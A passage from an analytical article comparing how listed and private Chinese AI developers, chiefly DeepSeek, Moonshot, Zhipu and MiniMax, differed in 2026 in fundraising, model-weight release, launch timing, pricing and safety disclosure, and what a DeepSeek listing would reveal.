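DeepSeek also got a good price. In its second round, it received about 6.1 billion yuan per 1% of the company. Zhipu received the equivalent of about 6.5 billion in July, when its shares were near their peak, but by late November 1% of Zhipu was worth only about 1.3 billion yuan on the stock market. Private valuations change only when a company negotiates a deal, so DeepSeek avoided a public fall in its valuation. A private company that sells shares at the right moment can keep a high valuation for months.

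Listing still let Zhipu raise money faster than DeepSeek. Zhipu sold its July shares within hours, while DeepSeek's second round took about three months. Moonshot and DeepSeek may also have benefited indirectly from the stock market, because private investors pay more when they expect to sell to the public later.

### Five decisions compared

The table uses the earlier results for the listed companies. The launch intervals also include two recent releases, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro in October.

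| Decision | Alibaba and Tencent | Zhipu and MiniMax | DeepSeek and Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending relative to revenue | Tencent's capex was 10.5% of revenue in 2025, before its large increase | Lost 2.1 and 2.5 times their revenue in the first half of 2026 | DeepSeek lost about 1.5 times its revenue from January to July; no figure for Moonshot |
| Model weights | Most of Alibaba's flagships closed | Mostly open, after delays of up to about 25 days | Open, on launch day until K3.1 Pro |
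| Median days between launches in 2026 | Too many Qwen versions to count consistently | 62 and 63 | 111 and 86 |
| Prices | Alibaba cut the cost of using its flagship | Zhipu raised prices; MiniMax halved one | DeepSeek cut prices; Moonshot charged about as much as Anthropic's Sonnet |
| Safety disclosure | Alibaba Cloud graded D− | Zhipu graded D− | DeepSeek graded F; Moonshot described a restriction on K3.1 Pro |

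The table compares the start-ups' losses instead of the usual ratio of capex to revenue because they rent most of their computing. The Information reports that DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan and a net loss of about 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026. Its costs were therefore roughly 170 million yuan a month, less than half of what Zhipu spent on research and development alone. High-Flyer may have paid for some of DeepSeek's computing without it appearing in those figures.

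At its rate of loss from January to July, the money DeepSeek raised in 2026 would last more than a century, so it must be planning to spend far more. It made that decision as an unlisted company. MiniMax also planned to spend more after its July share sale, nearly tripling its research spending. Both companies raised money before a planned increase in spending, but only MiniMax raised it from public investors.

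DeepSeek and Moonshot used to publish model weights on launch day, while Zhipu and MiniMax began to delay theirs. MiniMax continued to do so with M3.1 Flash, whose weights TechNode listed as released on 23 October, 25 days after the preview. Moonshot then waited 12 days before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, seven weeks after it had applied to list. This delay could be an early sign of revenue pressure before a listing, but it could equally be a safety precaution or a way to ration scarce computing. One delay is too little evidence to tell which.

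Listed start-ups launched models more often in 2026. By the count used here, Moonshot launched them less often than in 2025, when its median interval was 59 days, although 华尔街见闻 reports that it sped up to about one release every three months. Moonshot launched K2.5 in January and K3 in July, and it had a funding round in each of those months. DeepSeek released V4 about a week after reports of its first fundraising. Private companies may therefore time launches for investors too, but a company that raises money almost continuously will launch most of its models near a funding round by chance.

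Whether a company is listed does not predict its prices well. DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent, which left its output about 35 times cheaper than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Moonshot priced K3 roughly level with Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, according to 钛媒体's *月之暗面已向投资人发送上市议案，预计最快六个月内在港IPO*. Of the listed companies, Zhipu raised prices and MiniMax cut one. A better explanation is that companies charged more when demand for a model was high and computing was scarce, as Zhipu did in February and Moonshot did in July.

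The revenue figures give slightly more support to the idea that listed companies pursue sales harder. Zhipu earned twice as much in six months as DeepSeek did in seven, although DeepSeek was far better known abroad. But Zhipu had an established sales business long before it listed, and DeepSeek had chosen not to build one.

Flattering revenue figures for DeepSeek have also begun to appear. In July, The Information put its annualised revenue at US$400 million to US$500 million. At that rate, DeepSeek would have brought in US$67 million to US$83 million in June and July alone, nearly as much as, or more than, the US$70.7 million reported for January to July. The two figures probably use different definitions of revenue. A private company can circulate a number like this through unnamed people without publishing accounts to compare it with.

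**Safety disclosure.** DeepSeek's failing grade is consistent with listed companies having to publish more, but the gap between an F and a D− is small. Moonshot's decision to remove cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training was more informative than anything Zhipu or MiniMax has said about a particular model. Moonshot had already applied to list by then, so the decision can't be attributed to freedom from stock market pressure.

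### Why the comparison is weak

The companies differ greatly in size, which complicates the comparison. Alibaba and Tencent can spend more on chips in a quarter than Zhipu and MiniMax raised in all of 2026, and DeepSeek had about a third as many employees in September as Zhipu had at the end of 2025. Whoever owns it, a small research company can ignore consumer products or sales in a way that Tencent cannot. ByteDance is large enough to compare with Alibaba and Tencent, but its accounts are not public.

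Founders control both DeepSeek, which is private, and MiniMax, which is listed: Liang controls the former and Yan Junjie the latter. If voting power mattered most, MiniMax should behave more like DeepSeek than like Zhipu, where each share has one vote. But MiniMax is closer to Zhipu in how it releases weights and how long it waits between launches. This suggests that the need for money from public investors explains the firms' behaviour better than shareholder votes do, although MiniMax and Zhipu compete directly and may simply copy each other.

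The state influences both groups. In late April 2026, China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, ByteDance and another start-up, StepFun, not to accept American money in funding rounds without government approval, according to Lazarus. She cites PitchBook figures showing that government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 a year before 2018. Private companies that lose access to American investors have more reason to list at home or accept state money. Some apparent effects of listing could therefore result from government decisions.

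The companies also differ in their access to chips. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei chips, which should make its service to customers less vulnerable to new US restrictions, while Moonshot ran short of computing power after K3. Depending on its chip supply, a company may be able to cut prices and serve everyone, or it may raise prices or turn customers away. An outsider could mistake any of these responses for a result of investor pressure.

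The companies also own parts of each other. Tencent was considering investing about 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek's June round, according to The Next Web, and its 9.57% of the second-round partnership would have cost about another 10 billion if the reported total is right. Together, the two investments would exceed the 18 billion yuan Tencent spent on its own Hunyuan models and Yuanbao chatbot in 2025. Neither investment would count as capex. A listed company can therefore fund research at a private company even if its own shareholders might have resisted paying for that research directly.

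Finally, Moonshot and DeepSeek may already be acting like listed companies. The day after K3's launch, while Moonshot was seeking shareholders' approval to list, its president announced on social media that annualised revenue from business customers had grown several-fold. Zhipu and MiniMax, which are listed, promote the same measure but also have to publish accounts. If private companies change their behaviour a year before they list, comparing them with listed ones will make the effect of listing look smaller than it is.

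### What DeepSeek's listing would let researchers observe

DeepSeek had no outside investors at first, then took on investors who mostly cannot vote or sell their shares. If it lists, it will also have a daily share price. If its releases or spending changed after the outside investment but before the listing, that would suggest outside money was the cause. A change that began only after the listing would suggest the influence of the stock market.

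| What to measure | Before June 2026 | A sign of stock market influence after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before publishing weights | None, where the timing is clear | Regular delays, or a closed flagship |
| Launch dates | Irregular, with gaps of up to 144 days | More launches shortly before results or share sales |
| Prices | Very low | Higher prices despite spare computing power |
| Research | First call on money, by Liang's account | Cuts after a fall in the share price |
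| Safety | No published framework | Test results or risk limits that investors ask for |

Researchers would have to set the starting point before the fundraising began in April 2026, because a company may already change its behaviour in the months just before it lists. DeepSeek's prospectus should show its past spending, and perhaps how much of its computing High-Flyer paid for.

The STAR Market would also require DeepSeek to publish quarterly accounts, while Moonshot would have to report only every six months if it lists only in Hong Kong. Kraft and colleagues' results for American companies suggest that this would put DeepSeek under more pressure than Moonshot to protect short-term profit. Two companies are far too few to settle the question, but they publish similar models and would list within perhaps a year of each other.

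The five-year ban on selling could weaken the test. If it still applies after the listing, the June investors cannot sell until 2031, and only a small part of DeepSeek may trade at first. The price could then swing as wildly as Zhipu's did while Liang kept control and had enough cash to ignore it. A fall in the share price would affect his budget only once he needed to sell more shares, so the best evidence may come years after the listing.

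After either DeepSeek or Moonshot lists, the other can serve as a private comparison until it lists too. Once both have listed, ByteDance and StepFun will be among the few large private developers left, and ByteDance's spending will still be hidden.
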